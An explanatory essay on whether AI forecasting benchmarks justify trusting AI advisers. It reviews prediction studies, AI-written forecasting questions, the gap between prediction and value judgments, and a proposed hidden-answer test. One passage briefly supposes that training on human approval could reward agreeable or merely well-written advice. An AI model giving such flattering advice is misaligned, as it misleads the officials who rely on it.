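People want to use trusted AI advisers to help decide what to research, among other things, and models have done surprisingly well in this area. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered findings. The models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists.

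Good forecasting results don't always come from general ability. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked AI systems to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A model they had trained for the task and connected to a search tool was right 77% of the time, while leading models without that training did no better than guessing. On a smaller set of language-processing ideas, the trained system scored 64% and human experts 49%. Models apparently needed specific training to predict research outcomes well, which counts against easy transfer from one kind of forecast to another.

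Experiments that assign people to treatments at random have another advantage as a test. They answer causal questions about the real world, because differences between the people can't explain the difference between the groups. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. That is better evidence of causal forecasting than the game provides, though a correlation shows only that the model identified which effects were relatively large. Most of the treatments were also short texts that might change an opinion, which are very different from a new tax or a ceasefire.

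All three studies concern experiments that someone had already thought worth running. A laboratory choosing its direction needs to know which experiment would be most informative, and a model could correctly predict the result of every experiment on a list yet fail to identify that none of them would be informative.

### Choosing what to ask

Good Judgment says that no benchmark measures this earlier stage, the work of deciding which questions to ask. The head of its question team tried it informally in late 2025. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes giving four chatbots a detailed prompt for forecasting questions on the war in Ukraine:

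- ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto anything the Security Council proposes.
- Gemini wrote questions that needed exact casualty counts and positions to the kilometre, which nobody has.
- Claude set a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without saying how to measure them.
- Grok often wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting ended.

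These are real faults, but Adler, who writes such questions professionally, didn't score the chatbots or compare them with human writers in a blind test. The models are also a year old.

Bosse and colleagues got much better results from a more elaborate system, also in late 2025. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could later find the answer. After removing weak questions and duplicates, the system kept 1,499. A human expert examined 100 of these and judged that three had to be annulled. From this, the researchers estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

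Web search seems to explain part of the difference between the two trials. In earlier experiments without it, models wrote questions such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025, after its organisers had already postponed it to 2026. Filtering must also have contributed, because one trial discarded nearly nine drafts in ten, while Adler judged unfiltered drafts.

A clear question can still be useless. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the system's questions, accepting about 75%, rejecting 8% as flawed, and setting aside 17% as trivial or uninteresting. They did not assess whether an answer would change anyone's plans.

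A question's informativeness can be measured by how much its answer would be expected to improve another forecast. Suppose an official thinks a war has a 10% chance of spreading. Question A is equally likely to resolve Yes or No, and the answer would move that estimate to 11% or 9%. Question B has a 20% chance of a Yes, which would raise the estimate to 34%, while a No would lower it to 4%. The expected improvement in the official's Brier score equals the average squared change in the estimate, which is 0.0001 for A and 0.0144 for B. Question B is 144 times as informative by this measure, yet a benchmark would score forecasts on both in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute worked on generating informative questions in its 2024 project *Conditional Trees*, so the skill of asking them may be measurable even though the leaderboards don't measure it.

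### Prediction and what matters

Some of what people call judgment is separate from prediction. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, divides a decision into a prediction of what will happen and a judgment of how much each result is worth. When machines make prediction cheaper, judgment becomes more valuable because people can use it in more decisions.

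Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a flood, and evacuation would prevent the harm. Evacuating is worthwhile if

probability of flood × harm prevented > cost of evacuating

One official thinks the harm would be 8 times as bad as the disruption of an evacuation, so would evacuate only if its probability were above 12.5%. Another puts more weight on the lives at risk, thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad, and would evacuate above 5%. They accept the same forecast and reach opposite decisions, and a more accurate forecast of 11% would not change either decision.

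Part of their disagreement may be factual, such as how many people would drown, and a good forecaster can help with that part. But no future event will settle how to weigh a death against a week of lost wages for thousands of people. Researchers could ask a model to forecast what most people will believe about such trade-offs in 2050 and eventually grade its answer, but that would only test whether it can predict opinion, and people in 2050 may be mistaken.

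A forecasting record can support trust in an adviser's factual claims, but it is not evidence about the adviser's values. An adviser could accurately predict the consequences of terrible policies and still recommend them.

Advice also affects events in a way that benchmark forecasts don't. If a government hears that a bank will probably fail and rescues it, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. If depositors hear it and withdraw their money, the forecast may cause the failure. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz on the extreme case, in which the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

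### How selection limits the inference

To grade forecasts fairly, organisers need questions with a public answer, a precise wording and a date not too far off. These requirements exclude most of what people want advice about. Bosse and colleagues' system, for example, kept only questions that its checking agents rated "great" for clarity and "very certainly" answerable, all due within about three months. The system would reject a minister's question about whether sanctions are working. It might accept a question about whether Russia's oil revenue will exceed a given sum in the next quarter, but the answer would not settle the minister's question, because a war elsewhere could raise revenue even if the sanctions did what their designers intended.

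Suppose a tenth of the questions that matter to a government are gradable, and a system has an average Brier score of 0.10 on them. Its average over all the questions could be anywhere from 0.01, if it is perfect on the rest, to 0.91, if it is certain and wrong every time. Nobody expects either extreme, but we can narrow the range only by assuming that the other questions are similar to the gradable ones, and a better score on the gradable tenth does not support that assumption.

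Some limits of forecasting tests are design choices. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus also asks for distributions over numbers, and Chandak and colleagues trained a model mainly on open-ended questions. Testing longer horizons is mostly a matter of waiting. But changing the format cannot remove the need for a public answer, so questions whose answers nobody will ever have cannot be graded.

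### The case for trusting a good forecaster anyway

Often, a factual question cannot be graded simply because nobody kept or released the answer. Forecasting skill seems likely to carry over to such questions. For example, a model would estimate the number of soldiers who died in a battle from the size of the forces, the weapons and the reports of survivors, whether or not the army published a count. If the model estimates published casualties well across many wars, it would be odd for it to have no skill on battles whose records were lost.

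There is also some direct support. When Chandak and colleagues trained their model to be better calibrated on news questions, its calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge exams. Models that forecast real data well also tended to do well in the simulated games.

The most persuasive reason to consider forecasting records on questions that cannot be graded is that people who advise governments on strategy usually have no measured record at all. Tetlock found that many respected experts predicted little better than chance. A minister must rely on someone's advice, and can reasonably choose between two equally plausible and equally informed advisers by preferring the one who has forecast well for years, even if that record is only weak evidence about the decision in question. This argument supports consulting a proven system alongside other advisers, but not letting it decide.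 It weakens the more a question depends on values or involves policies with no precedent.

Models could be worse at ungradable questions than their forecasting records suggest, because developers can't use outcomes to find and correct bad answers as they can with gradable questions. The only feedback is whether people like an answer, and training on that feedback may reward advice that is agreeable or merely well written.

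### Hiding the answers

Researchers could test whether forecasting skill carries over by asking questions that seem ungradable at the time but whose answers later become known. Unpublished randomised trials, sealed court settlements and government papers awaiting release could all supply such questions. The questions should resemble real requests for advice, such as which of three programmes would most reduce truancy. They should also be mixed with questions that have no answer, so that a system can't tell which ones will be graded. Each system would write its advice first and then give probabilities for the facts on which the advice depends.

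Once the answers were known, the researchers would compare each system's accuracy with its ordinary forecasting score. If the best systems scored 0.10 on ordinary questions and 0.13 on the hidden ones, and the ranking stayed much the same, a benchmark record would be a good guide to this sort of advice. If they scored 0.24 on the hidden questions and the ranking changed greatly, the record would be close to useless. Including human advisers would show whether people lose as much accuracy as the AI systems do. Comparing models of similar general ability would also help.

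The answers must also be absent from the models' training data. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from a set of questions about late 2025 because the model's training data ran to January 2026 and its forecasts showed signs that the outcomes had leaked. Results from unpublished trials are less likely to be in training data than those from old archives, since fewer people have written about them. Such trials also answer causal questions directly, and the teams that run them often know the results months before anyone else.
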